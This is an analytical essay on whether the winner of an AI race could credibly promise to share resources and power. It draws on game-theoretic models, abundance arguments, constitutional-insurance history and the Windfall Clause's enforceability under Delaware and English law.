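Li doesn't discuss sincerity, but extends a version of the result to penalties that hurt the promiser and compensate nobody. A guilty conscience is such a penalty, and outsiders can't see it. If the result carries over, a conscientious contender can't get more trust than its rivals would give the least conscientious contender they think it might be. In the two-power example, the least conscientious contender would keep almost everything, so almost no promise to share would be believable.

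This is much harsher than the 54 per cent threshold, where a rival weighs the good contenders against the bad. It probably overstates the problem, because Li's model covers a single deal and relies on a particular assumption about how people interpret unexpected offers. Real contenders have track records, and employees who talk to outsiders. Li's practical lesson, that only measures which improve the worst case help, is useful even if the theorem is too strong. A penalty that would restrain the least trustworthy contender may do more for an honest contender than further proof of the honest contender's good intentions.

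### Who wins, and who comes next

Even if most contenders are sincere, the winner may not be. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that people who run projects to build AGI tend to like power. He also expects the most ruthless to strike first, because ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction. Suppose four of six contenders are sincere, but each insincere one is twice as likely to win as each sincere one because it takes risks the others won't. The chance that a sincere contender wins is then 50 per cent, which is below the threshold for a promise of half.

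Herd's best hope still depends on good motives. He hopes that the first leaders to talk to a superhuman AI will see the danger, halt further development worldwide and share the benefits widely. One reader of his post pointed out that if striking first wins, decent people could do it too. The opposite selection effect is also possible, since reckless developers may lose control of their own AI before they win. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, but the harder powerful AI is to control, the more the race probably favours careful people.

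Even if the winner's original leaders keep their values, their successors may not feel bound by the promise. The students in Vanberg's experiment felt little obligation to keep promises that somebody else had made. An institution can do better, because its new leaders inherit an office and its customs along with the promise. When Washington retired after two terms as president, he set an example that his successors followed until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940. The custom had no law behind it, though voters helped to enforce it, and Theodore Roosevelt sought a third term in 1912 and lost. Americans made the limit part of the Constitution in 1951. A promise of shared deliberation would probably have to last longer than that custom did, without voters to enforce it.

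Large differences in power seem to make promises less reliable. If Anyone Builds It mentions Mir Jafar, an army commander whom the East India Company helped become ruler of Bengal in 1757 in return for money and privileges. The Company removed him three years later, when he could no longer pay what it wanted, and soon ruled Bengal itself. The same page also discusses broken treaties with Native American tribes, and suggests that the colonists' moral instincts may have switched off for strangers who couldn't threaten them.

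But it also notes that some Europeans mostly kept their treaties, that some of those tribes survive today, and that many rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously. Most of the students in the experiments also kept promises to strangers who could not punish them. But those strangers were fellow students, whereas the winner of an AI race would be dealing with recent enemies, and its leaders might believe that they would use the resources better.

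## Will abundance make the promises cheap to keep?

A winner would need little concern for others to keep its promises if keeping them cost almost nothing. Several people who write about transformative AI expect it to create so much wealth that even a winner who cared only slightly about anyone else would give up little by sharing.

### A small slice of an enormous economy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider the cost of paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. In 2018 it would have cost about $300 trillion, more than twice what the world produced. If the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of its output would be enough. That would take about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, but the economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level AI the economy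 might double every year or even every month.

After that, the winner could keep the same promise with an ever smaller share of its wealth. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output would give everybody in the world an excellent life. Giving 0.1 per cent rather than nothing would then matter far more than giving 10 per cent rather than 0.1. They compare this to a planner who cares at least a little about farm animals. While her country is poor, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. Once the country is rich enough, she discourages it, however little she cares about the animals.

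Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied the idea to rivals in a 2018 talk and a later article, both called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A "Paretotopian" future is one that almost everyone today would strongly prefer to the present. Suppose two rivals each hold half of today's resources, and the total then grows a thousandfold. An even split would make each rival 1,000 times richer, while seizing 90 per cent would make one of them 1,800 times richer. From where they stand today, those two gains look much the same, and trying to seize the larger share could start a war.

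William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that leaders who knew what was coming might care far more about managing it well than about getting a slightly larger share of the gains. They add that shared abundance "isn't guaranteed", because a small group could end up with the gains.

### What would half of everything cost?

A winner keeps its promise if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain. Suppose first that the winner in the two-power example cares only about the order of magnitude of its wealth. Giving away half lowers its score on the logarithmic scale by 0.30, from 4 to about 3.70. Giving away 1 per cent, or 100 units, lowers it by about 0.004. Those 100 units would take the loser from 1 unit to about 100, raising its score by about 2, which is more than 450 times the winner's loss.

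Whether 0.30 is a lot depends on what would happen to a winner that broke its promise. Suppose breaking it carries some chance of a war or revolt that would leave the winner with a single unit. The table shows how large that chance must be for the winner to keep its promise.

| Share promised | Cost, if only orders of magnitude matter | Risk that deters this winner | Risk that deters a winner who counts every unit equally |
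|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 7.5% | 50% |

A small risk of disaster is therefore enough to make the winner keep even a promise to give away half, if it cares about orders of magnitude. A fine doesn't have this advantage, because a winner fined 4,000 units for keeping all 10,000 would still have 6,000. That is more than the 5,000 it would have after giving away half, so any winner that prefers more wealth to less would break the promise. Abundance makes a winner easier to deter only when it would lose something other than wealth by breaking the promise, such as its safety or self-respect.

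Abundance also helps much more with promises of a fixed amount than with promises of a share. A winner who gives away half of 20 units loses 0.30 on the same scale, as does one who gives away half of 10,000. But a winner who gives away 10 units loses 0.30 if it has 20 and about 0.0004 if it has 10,000. If the economy grew another thousandfold after reaching the size Bostrom and colleagues describe, their basic income would take 0.005 per cent of output instead of 5 per cent.

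Drexler's argument also requires leaders to choose between the fair split and the grab in a single decision, while they still have today's wealth. As he explains in a note to the article, a scale that counts only orders of magnitude treats a rise from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as equal to one from $100 million to $200 million, but most people earning $100,000 would care far more about the first.

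If a winner's sense of how much is enough grows with its wealth, that is a serious problem for a promise that falls due later. Before the race, the difference between becoming 1,000 and 1,800 times richer looks trivial. After the race, when the winner already has everything, the same difference is nearly half of what it owns. Abundance is therefore a weaker reason to honour an agreement to share than to sign one. A winner might keep its old sense of how much is enough for a few years, in which case promises that fall due soon after the victory are safer than those that fall due decades later.

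### What would a winner do with so much?

How much a winner gives up by sharing depends on what they want. A leader who has no use for more than 1,000 units loses nothing by giving away 5,000 surplus units. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a hopeful version of this idea, in which most people want some things for themselves and also want to do some good. What they get for themselves matters less and less as they get more, while each extra unit spent on doing good keeps much of its value. So as they get richer, they should eventually spend almost every additional unit on doing good.

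Forethought accepts only part of the argument, because selfish wants can be unlimited too. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that. Bostrom and colleagues give a higher figure of about 10 per cent for the ten richest Americans.

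Countries haven't become more generous as they have grown richer either. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of 0.7 per cent of national income for foreign aid. They are much richer now, but their average has stayed between roughly 0.2 and 0.4 per cent.

Generous motives can make a winner less willing to share with a rival. Suppose a leader gains one unit of utility each time his personal wealth grows tenfold. He also has a cause, such as filling distant galaxies with happy people, and gains 0.001 units of utility for each unit of wealth he spends on it. While he has less than about 430 units of wealth, he spends nothing on the cause because he gains more by keeping each unit for himself. With 10,000 units, he keeps about 430 and spends the rest on the cause. Handing 5,000 units to a rival would then lower his utility by 5, more than 16 times the loss he would suffer if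 he had no cause. His values are the same as before the race, but nobody could have learned of the cause from how he spent his money then.

Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises this as a general worry. After superintelligence, many groups may value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, because they have already satisfied their other wants. They would then have much less to gain from trading with one another.

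A winner whose goals would use vast resources can still satisfy people who want much less by giving up a small share. In one of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary ideas of a good life get the Milky Way, while those who want as much happiness as possible in the universe get all the other galaxies they can reach. Both groups get nearly everything they want. There may be 10 billion reachable galaxies, so this winner could easily promise one but would have strong reasons to resist promising half.

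A company probably comes close to valuing every additional dollar equally, because its many shareholders can each use another one. A mission doesn't necessarily change this, since a company that exists to benefit all of humanity can always find more good to do with the money. States are harder to classify. It may be possible to satisfy most citizens' material wants, but governments also compare themselves with other governments.

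For a winner that cares mainly about outranking others, abundance does little to make an even split more attractive, because the split leaves it level with its rival whether each has 10 units or 5,000. It can still be generous and stay far ahead, for example by keeping 9,900 units and giving the loser 100. Drexler similarly argues that large differences in wealth are compatible with a high standard of living for everyone, but he considers the desire for power over others a more serious problem.

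### Do people share less when more is at stake?

Economists have studied this mostly with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Dictators give away about 28 per cent on average. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 18 comparisons of dictators who divided small and large sums. The share they gave was 0.145 standard deviations lower with large sums. If individual gifts typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, that is a drop of about 3 points.

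The drop seemed to grow with the difference in stakes. If the large sum is $R$ times the small one, the best-fitting line for the drop, in standard deviations, is

$$d=-0.048+0.243\log_{10}R.$$

In the two-power example, the winner's wealth grows a thousandfold, so the predicted drop is 0.68. Under the same assumption about how much gifts differ, the average share would fall from 28 per cent to about 15. The winner would still give nearly 1,500 units, compared with perhaps 3 before. If the pattern held, people would break promises to give a fixed share while giving away far more than they ever had.

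But the line is unreliable when extended that far. In the typical dictator experiment, the larger sum was only $20. No dictator experiment in the analysis compared stakes more than a hundredfold apart, and the only two comparisons that reached a hundredfold come from one study in Bangladesh, with 45 people in each. One found a very large drop and the other a slight rise. The relationship was statistically significant only under a lenient test.

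The experiments also don't test the main effect that abundance is supposed to have, which is to leave people with nothing more they want to buy. Even the largest sums were worth only about 100 days' wages, and people who could satisfy every want might be much more generous than the line predicts. But the winners of the race might also be less generous than it predicts. Larney and colleagues excluded games in which players had earned the money, because people give away less of what they have earned, and a company that had spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars on winning would be unlikely to treat the prize as a windfall.

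If the second player in the ultimatum game rejects the offer, both players get nothing. Higher stakes had almost no effect on offers in the 13 comparisons that Larney and colleagues combined, perhaps because the players making them had more to lose and were more afraid of rejection. They might have overestimated that risk. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) describes an experiment in India that used sums of up to 20,000 rupees, when a day's wage was about 100. As the sums grew, the rejection rate for equally unfair offers fell toward zero.

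Abundance makes the weaker side's threat to refuse a small share less credible. Few people would refuse 1 per cent of a fortune out of pride, even if the winner had promised them half.

### Wealth can grow, but control can't

Anthropic's plan to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund is the kind of promise that abundance makes easy to keep. Giving away 5 per cent reduces a holding by about 0.02 orders of magnitude, whatever the company is worth. But Anthropic would share only wealth, because it keeps control of the fund.

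A larger economy doesn't create more control to share. If humanity has to decide whether to settle other star systems, giving one party a larger say leaves everybody else with a smaller one. Greater wealth also raises the stakes of the decision. Suppose a winner values every unit of resources equally and thinks shared deliberation would use them only 60 per cent as well as the winner would alone. It would then expect to lose the equivalent of 4,000 units by giving up the right to decide if there are 10,000 to use, and 4 million if there are 10 million.

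Bostrom and colleagues think that most people value extra power, like extra wealth, less the more they already have. They point out that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. This gives ordinary people a good reason to want power spread widely, but it is less reassuring about the winner, who may have entered the race because it wanted an unusual amount of power.

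Even a winner that doesn't want power for its own sake might be afraid to share it. Suppose that giving the loser an equal army creates a 5 per cent chance that the loser will one day use it to reduce the winner to a single unit of wealth. If the winner holds 10,000 units and values every tenfold increase equally, accepting that risk is as bad for it as giving away 37 per cent of its wealth. If it held only 20 units, the equivalent loss would be 14 per cent. The richer winner has more to lose, so it will give up a larger share of its wealth to keep its rival weak. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same tendency as good news, because people who put a higher premium on avoiding catastrophe as they get richer will invest more in safety, but a winner may see its rival as the catastrophe to avoid.

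Drexler answers that defences could become strong enough for one party to hold great resources without threatening another, though he says the question needs more investigation. He may be right, especially about space. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so two powers that each held half of them might have little to fear from each other.

The same fact makes it more tempting to take them all. If defenders have the advantage, whoever reaches a star system first can keep it indefinitely, and getting there may take little energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to send 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light is less than the Sun gives off in a minute.

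Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever seized the solar system's unclaimed resources could gain perhaps a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth, and outgrow everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Russia as a precedent. It was a modest state in the mid-1500s, but by 1900 it had expanded its territory fiftyfold, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it remains powerful largely thanks to that land. Giving away a share of space would also give away future power, so a winner that fears a challenger has the same reason to withhold space as to withhold an army.

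The table sorts the promises by what happens to the cost of keeping them as the winner gets richer.

| Promise | Cost as the winner gets richer |
|---|---|
| A set income or free services for everyone | Falls towards nothing |
| A fixed share of wealth | Stays the same if orders of magnitude matter, and grows if every unit counts |
| Votes or a veto | Grows with what the decision is worth to the winner |
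| Military parity | Grows, because the winner has more to lose |
| A share of space | Grows if the share could support a future challenger |

Abundance protects the first of these promises well, as long as the winner cares at least slightly about the people it promised. But an income without a vote is still insecure, because the winner decides every year whether to keep paying it. Forethought points out that a majority could also ban things that only a minority values, so people in that minority might receive the money but be unable to spend it on what they care about most.

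Most people would never have had a veto over a superpower, so a secure income many times larger than today's would still be a very good outcome for them. But a rival government that gives up its own AI project in return for parity or a veto is relying on the promises that abundance makes harder to keep.

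## Does not knowing who will win give rivals a reason to bind themselves?

Until the AI race is over, any contender could lose. Even a selfish contender therefore has a reason to want promises to hold, because they may end up restraining a rival who wins. This insurance motive can influence people who would happily keep everything if they won, but only while the result is in doubt.

### Agreeing on rules before knowing whom they will help

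In the 1980s the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan used this idea to explain how people with conflicting interests could agree on a constitution. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the support price of milk because he knows it would cost him money. He might still accept a permanent rule against political interference with any price, since he can't easily tell whether he would gain or lose from it over the years. Brennan and Buchanan called this the veil of uncertainty. It differs from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to imagine not knowing who they are, because the farmer knows who he is and is unsure only how the rule will affect him.

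Suppose a community considered holding a lottery for the power to imprison anyone for any length of time. Every citizen would have the same chance of winning, but almost all would reject the idea, because they would lose far more by being at the winner's mercy than they would gain by winning. A race for a decisive strategic advantage resembles this lottery, except that the contenders can improve their own chances.

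Brennan and Buchanan's theory requires everyone affected to agree. *Rules for Non-Radicals*, Econlib's review of their book *The Reason of Rules*, calls it an open question whether uncertainty is enough to make that possible. It is not enough for AI, because most countries already know they won't win. The wish to insure against losing can bring together only the few contenders with a real chance of winning.

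### Politicians who expect to lose office

Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, argues that politicians create courts with the power to strike down laws because they want insurance against losing elections. The people who write a constitution don't know who will win later elections, and a strong court constrains the winners and protects the losers. They should want one if the chance of losing, multiplied by the harm of losing, is greater than the harm of being constrained by the court. If losing office would do a party 100 units of harm and the court would do it 30, the party should want the court whenever its chance of losing is above 30 per cent. Losing an AI race could be so much worse that even a small chance of losing should be enough for rivals to want limits on the winner.

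In France, Charles de Gaulle was confident of staying in power when he had a new constitution drafted in 1958. The constitution let only a few office-holders refer laws to the constitutional council, and only before the laws took effect. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose party was small, extended this right to minorities in parliament, and opposition parties have used it often since.

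Ginsburg also compared 18 formerly communist countries. If politicians create courts as insurance, a dominant party should choose a weak court because it expects to govern. A theory based on reassurance predicts the opposite, since small parties would insist on a strong court before they trusted a dominant party. He measured dominance by the gap in seat share between the two largest parties in parliament. A gap 10 percentage points wider was associated with about one fewer judge, and Ginsburg treats larger courts as more independent. A wider gap was also associated with shorter terms for judges and less access to the court for citizens, but those two results could easily be due to chance. The sample is small, and he usually had to measure the gap at an election held after the constitution was written.

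If AI contenders behave like these parties, they will accept strong rules while the race is close, but a clear leader will accept only weak ones.

Findings from larger studies are mixed. In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), Ginsburg and Versteeg study 204 countries from 1781 to 2011 and find that domestic electoral politics drove the spread of courts with power over legislation. They find no general evidence that countries followed international norms. But *Institutional foundations of the uneven global spread of constitutional courts* attributes part of the spread since 1947 to the Venice Commission, a European body that advises countries on their constitutions. Boston, in *Political competition and judicial independence*, offers another explanation, that a divided legislature gives courts more room to act because it struggles to pass laws, however likely the government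 is to lose the next election.

Aydın's *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* compares 97 democracies and reports that intense political competition goes with more independent courts in advanced democracies and less independent ones in developing democracies. *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, by Gibler, Randazzo and Reid, agrees with earlier research that the insurance theory explains little until a state has become democratic. A government that fears losing can protect itself by making the courts fair, but it can also pressure judges to help it win. Contenders in the AI race have a similar choice between binding the eventual winner and trying harder to win.

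### What a deal is worth as the odds change

Forethought estimates how much two rivals would gain by insuring each other. In the two-power example, winning scores 4 and losing scores 0 on the base-10 logarithmic scale. Without a deal, a power with a chance $p$ of winning has an expected score of $4p$, which is as good as having $10^{4p}$ units for certain. At even odds that is only 100 units, so each side should accept any guarantee of more than 100.

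Between them the two powers need 200 units to be as well off as they would be without a deal. The other 9,800, or 98 per cent of the total, are the gain from dealing. In general the gain is

$$G(p)=10{,}000-10^{4p}-10^{4(1-p)}.$$

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the laggard will accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
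| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

The leader will agree to an even split if its chance of winning is no more than about 92 per cent. If its chance is 99 per cent, a deal is still possible, but the leader will insist on at least 91 per cent of everything.

The expected gain from a deal shrinks with time. Suppose both sides agree that one of them has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If this estimate already reflects everything they know, they can't expect it to move in a particular direction, but news will still move it. Say it will be either 70 or 90 per cent next year, with equal probability. A deal today would gain 8,409 units. A deal next year would gain 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685. The average is lower than today's gain because the gain falls faster as the leader approaches certainty, so a move to 90 per cent loses more than a move to 70 per cent adds.

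The leader has more reason than the laggard to wait in the hope of better odds. Suppose that, whenever they sign, each side gets the least it would accept plus half of the gain from signing.

- The leader would get 5,789 units today. If it waits, it will get 5,308 or 6,989, and on the logarithmic scale that gamble is worth about 6,091.
- The laggard would get 4,211 units today. If it waits, it will get 4,692 or 3,011, which is worth about 3,759.

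Waiting improves the leader's fallback far more than the laggard's, but the laggard can offer the leader a larger share to sign now. If they sign today and the leader takes 6,150 units, leaving 3,850 for the laggard, both do better than they would by waiting. Forethought concludes that rational rivals should sign as early as possible, whatever the odds. However, the laggard would have to admit that it was behind, which a government may find harder than giving up some future resources.

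### A deal that might not hold

Forethought remarks that a deal doesn't have to be certain to work. In fact, if signing leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged, any chance that the winner will keep its promise is enough. Let $q$ be that chance. At even odds, an equal split scores 3.7 for each side, and a broken promise puts them back to the coin flip, which scores 2. Signing is therefore worth

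$$3.7\,q+2\,(1-q),$$

which is more than 2 whenever $q$ is above zero. Even if the winner would keep its word only one time in four, signing makes the race worth 266 guaranteed units to each side instead of 100.

The result changes if the deal requires one side to slow down. That side's chance of winning then falls, and it will regret signing if the promise fails. A power that started with even odds and stops racing altogether needs 54 per cent confidence that the promise will be kept, as before. A power that only slows down needs less, as the table shows.

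| Its chance of winning after it slows down | Confidence it needs in the promise |
|---|---|
| 50% | Any above zero |
| 40% | 19% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 0% | 54% |

If both sides slow down equally, their odds against each other stay even, but a third contender that did not sign may overtake them. If the winner would keep its promise one time in four, both signatories would be worse off than before if the third contender's chance of winning rose from zero to more than about 17 per cent.

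It is easy to get rivals to sign a promise that requires them to give up nothing, but such a promise does little to slow the race. If rivals want more time for safety, at least one of them has to slow down, and the promise to do so must be believable.

### Do the contenders fit the model?

The model assumes that both sides dislike risk and agree about the odds, but either assumption could be wrong. The next table applies the same reasoning to contenders with different attitudes to risk and shows how optimistic both sides would have to be to reject an even split.

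| How contenders value resources | Least each will accept at even odds | An even split fails if each side puts its own chance above |
|---|---|---|
| By order of magnitude | 100 | 92% |
| By the square root | 2,550 | 70% |
| Every unit equally | 5,000 | 50% |

Square-root utility, which Forethought uses in another example, is an intermediate case. A contender with this utility function still dislikes risk, but would refuse an even split if it thought it had a 75 per cent chance of winning. Two rivals can't both have a 75 per cent chance, but neither can prove the other wrong until the race is over. People who lead AI companies and great powers have often got there by betting on themselves, so both sides seem likely to have this kind of optimism.

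Contenders that value every unit of resources equally, as companies probably come close to doing, have no reason to insure against losing. But losing might mean subjugation as well as poverty, which would make most governments more cautious than a calculation about resources alone suggests.

In Forethought's model, a contender rejects an even split only when it is more than 92 per cent sure of winning, so refusing would alarm its rival. A contender that wants to hide a large lead might therefore sign the deal and plan to break it.

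This calculation leaves out people outside the deal. Forethought's general argument for early deals is that they make everyone who signs better off by their own lights and hurt nobody else. The second claim is doubtful when two powers are dividing the future. Other countries would probably prefer two dominant powers to one, and Forethought expects a world with two systems to allow comparison, competition and some chance of leaving one for the other. But the two powers would be dividing resources, such as the stars, to which everyone else has an equal claim. Brennan and Buchanan would not regard such a deal as legitimate, because they reject agreements that impose terms on people who never consented.

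### Who would slow down first?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest would lead two rival states to stop racing. The preprint has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

In their model, each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses avoids this risk and may still win, but its chances are lower if its rival races. The value of winning safely is 1, and $C$ is the harm of a catastrophe on the same scale. The table gives the value of $C$ above which each state would pause, calculated from their formulas for a race in which the loser gets nothing and capability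 matters much more than luck.

| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance | Always | 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance | 3.7 | 16.8 |

When the states are equal and catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. If catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. A clear leader pauses readily, since it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from an accident. The laggard is tempted to race because it has a chance to catch up while the leader is being cautious.

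Together, the two models suggest that a leader is willing to slow down but hesitant to sign a deal to share, and that the reverse is true of a laggard. They could trade, with the leader promising a share of the future and the laggard giving up its attempt to catch up. But the laggard would have to stop now, and the leader would only have to keep its promise later.

A promise to share can also make pausing more attractive. If the loser were sure to receive 30 per cent of the value of winning, the threshold for two equal states to pause together would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. A race that depended more on luck would have about the same effect. This fits the insurance motive, since states that are less sure of the result are more willing to hold back.

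The model is limited in that each state decides only once, both sides see the danger equally clearly, and the risk of catastrophe from racing is estimated from surveys of researchers. Roussel and colleagues also point out that they treat each state as a single actor, whereas an American government faces an election every four years. A president who expects to leave office before the race ends has less reason to give something up for insurance that would benefit a successor.

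### Signing before anyone is wise enough

An early deal requires an enormous decision before anyone understands it well. Forethought compares this with the rule that children can't sign long-term employment contracts or take on debt. Someone who can't imagine wanting more than they have might sell a claim to future resources, then discover uses for those resources that matter a great deal to them. If AI does most jobs by then, they couldn't make up the loss by working. Rich and well-connected people could also buy up such claims cheaply, as happened with Russia's privatization vouchers.

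Forethought suggests several safeguards, mostly for deals between individuals. People might have to show they understand what they are giving up before they can sign. The parties could agree to cancel the deal if an AI model they both chose later judges it badly conceived. Society could let deals settle who owns resources but not how they are used, or prohibit anyone from staking more than, say, 10 per cent of their future claim.

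A cap of this kind would preserve much of the benefit in the two-power example. The winner would keep 9,000 units and give the loser 1,000. If each side is equally likely to win, this deal is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split. The winner would also have less to gain by breaking its word. But the cap leaves nine-tenths of the future with the winner, so it would be a poor way to protect shared deliberation.

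A cancellation rule may be more dangerous between great powers than between individuals. The winner would be the party that wanted to cancel, and the loser would have to trust that the winner hadn't tampered with the model that decided whether to cancel. Forethought recommends gradually allowing the most promising deals. It most favors power-sharing deals between great powers, although it considers them the hardest to achieve.

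The objection that nobody is ready to decide applies less strongly to these deals than to deals about how to use the future. If two powers refuse to share because they want to understand more first, the decision will probably fall to whichever of them wins, and winning won't make that power any wiser. An agreement that leaves both with resources and a say would let them keep thinking. It would be premature if it also settled what they may do with their shares or permanently excluded everyone else.

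### When the winner no longer needs insurance

Ginsburg notes that everyone who writes a constitution wants the bargain to hold because they don't know where they will stand after the election, though each would try to escape it after winning. The winner still has reasons to put up with the constitutional court, because constitutions are hard to change and it may lose the next election and need the court's protection.

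Rivals' reasons to bind themselves can weaken. Bolivia's 2009 constitution allowed a president only two consecutive terms. In 2016 voters refused to relax the limit, but the following year the Constitutional Court set it aside, so President Evo Morales could run again. *The forms and limits of constitutions as political insurance* cites his government as one that removed the insurance in its own constitution with the help of the court meant to protect it.

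A reader made the same objection to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of its paper, writing that history is full of powerful parties dishonouring earlier deals. Both sides in the two-power example can sincerely want an institution that will bind the winner, and can fund it together while the odds are even. Once one of them has won, it faces no later race that it might lose, so the institution is only an expense to it.

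## Can a contract signed in advance bind the winner?

If a contract can bind the winner, rivals don't have to build a new institution, because courts already exist. The most detailed proposal for such a contract is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), under which AI firms would agree now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with the world economy.

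### What a firm would owe

The rates rise with profits, as in an income tax. In O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative schedule, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product (the world's total output in a year), 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world product, 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on those above 10 per cent.

Suppose a firm makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit. The table applies the same schedule to firms of other sizes.

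| Profits as a share of world product | Share of its profits that the firm owes |
|---|---|
| 0.06% (Apple in 2018) | 0% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 100% | 47% |

A firm that earned the whole world's income would owe nearly half of it, much like the winner in the two-power example. The 1 per cent band raises little money but has a legal purpose, because a firm that has already made small payments will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract.

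### Cheap to sign while a windfall is unlikely

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what signing would have cost a firm in 2019 that had a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Because investors value distant money less, they cut the value of each payment by a tenth for every year of delay. The payments are then worth about $65 billion if the windfall is certain, and $650 million at a 1 per cent chance (or about $1.1 billion by the usual method of dividing by 1.1 for each year). Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year in the same 2010 dollars.

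The cost rises steeply as a windfall gets closer. By the same method, a firm with an even chance of reaching it in ten years would be promising about $850 billion, 1,300 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore call the project time-sensitive. They also point out that managers who look after their shareholders should be less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely, so the firms with the best chance of winning are the hardest to recruit.

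A firm that signs early gets the benefits long before it has to pay. Customers and staff may prefer a firm that has promised to share, and governments may be less likely to seize it.

### Is the contract valid, and who could sue?

Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, requires directors to keep corporate gifts "reasonable". The state's courts take guidance from the federal tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of their income.

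O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He made $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013, but that doesn't show they were excessive when he received them. This seems like a good defence for an early signer. It would be much weaker for a firm that expected to earn 5 per cent of world product next year, because that firm would almost certainly have to give away more than 10 per cent of its profits.

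*England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the same contract under English law. A contract there normally requires each side to give something in return, unless the parties sign it as a deed, a formal type of document. Competition law is a more unusual risk. If developers publicly urged one another to sign, the regulator might treat this as illegal coordination, which would make the contracts void. The analysis calls this unlikely but advises signatories not to publicise the clause heavily, although less publicity would bring them less of the goodwill they signed it to gain.

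The distributor, the body that receives the money and spends it for the public good, would have the right to sue. The public normally could not sue the firm, so enforcement would depend on the distributor's independence. If the firm funded the distributor or chose its board, the distributor might never go to court, or might agree to weaken the contract. Even an independent distributor would probably have little money until the windfall came, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the firm to pay the distributor's legal fees.

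### What could a court award?

Suppose the firm has made its $5 trillion and refuses to pay. The distributor can claim a definite sum, and a judge has no reason to doubt that the windfall happened. But ordinary damages would only give the distributor what it would have had if the firm had kept the contract. If the firm thinks it has a 90% chance of losing in court, refusing costs it an average of $439 billion plus legal fees, compared with $488 billion for paying. The firm therefore risks little by making the distributor sue, unless customers, staff or officials also punish it.

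A large penalty would fix this, but English courts won't enforce one that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Delaware had a similar rule. Some merger contracts make a buyer who wilfully abandons the deal pay the gain that shareholders would have received. *Lost-Premium Damages in M&A* describes how the court in *Crispo v. Musk* held that such terms were unenforceable penalties. Delaware then changed its law to allow them from August 2024. The change applies to mergers, but it shows that a legislature could also allow heavy penalties in windfall contracts.

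Damages work worse if the firm breaks the contract before the windfall arrives, for example by selling its most promising technology to avoid paying. An English court would then have to estimate the chance that the windfall would have happened. Suppose the true chance is 50 per cent and the payments would have been worth $1,000 billion, so the distributor's expected loss is $500 billion. A judge who puts the chance at 2 per cent will award $20 billion, and one who considers it "remote speculation" will award nothing. The firm knows more about its technology than anyone else and has an incentive to understate that chance in court. The parties could let a panel of experts make the estimate, but the firm would want sceptics on the panel.

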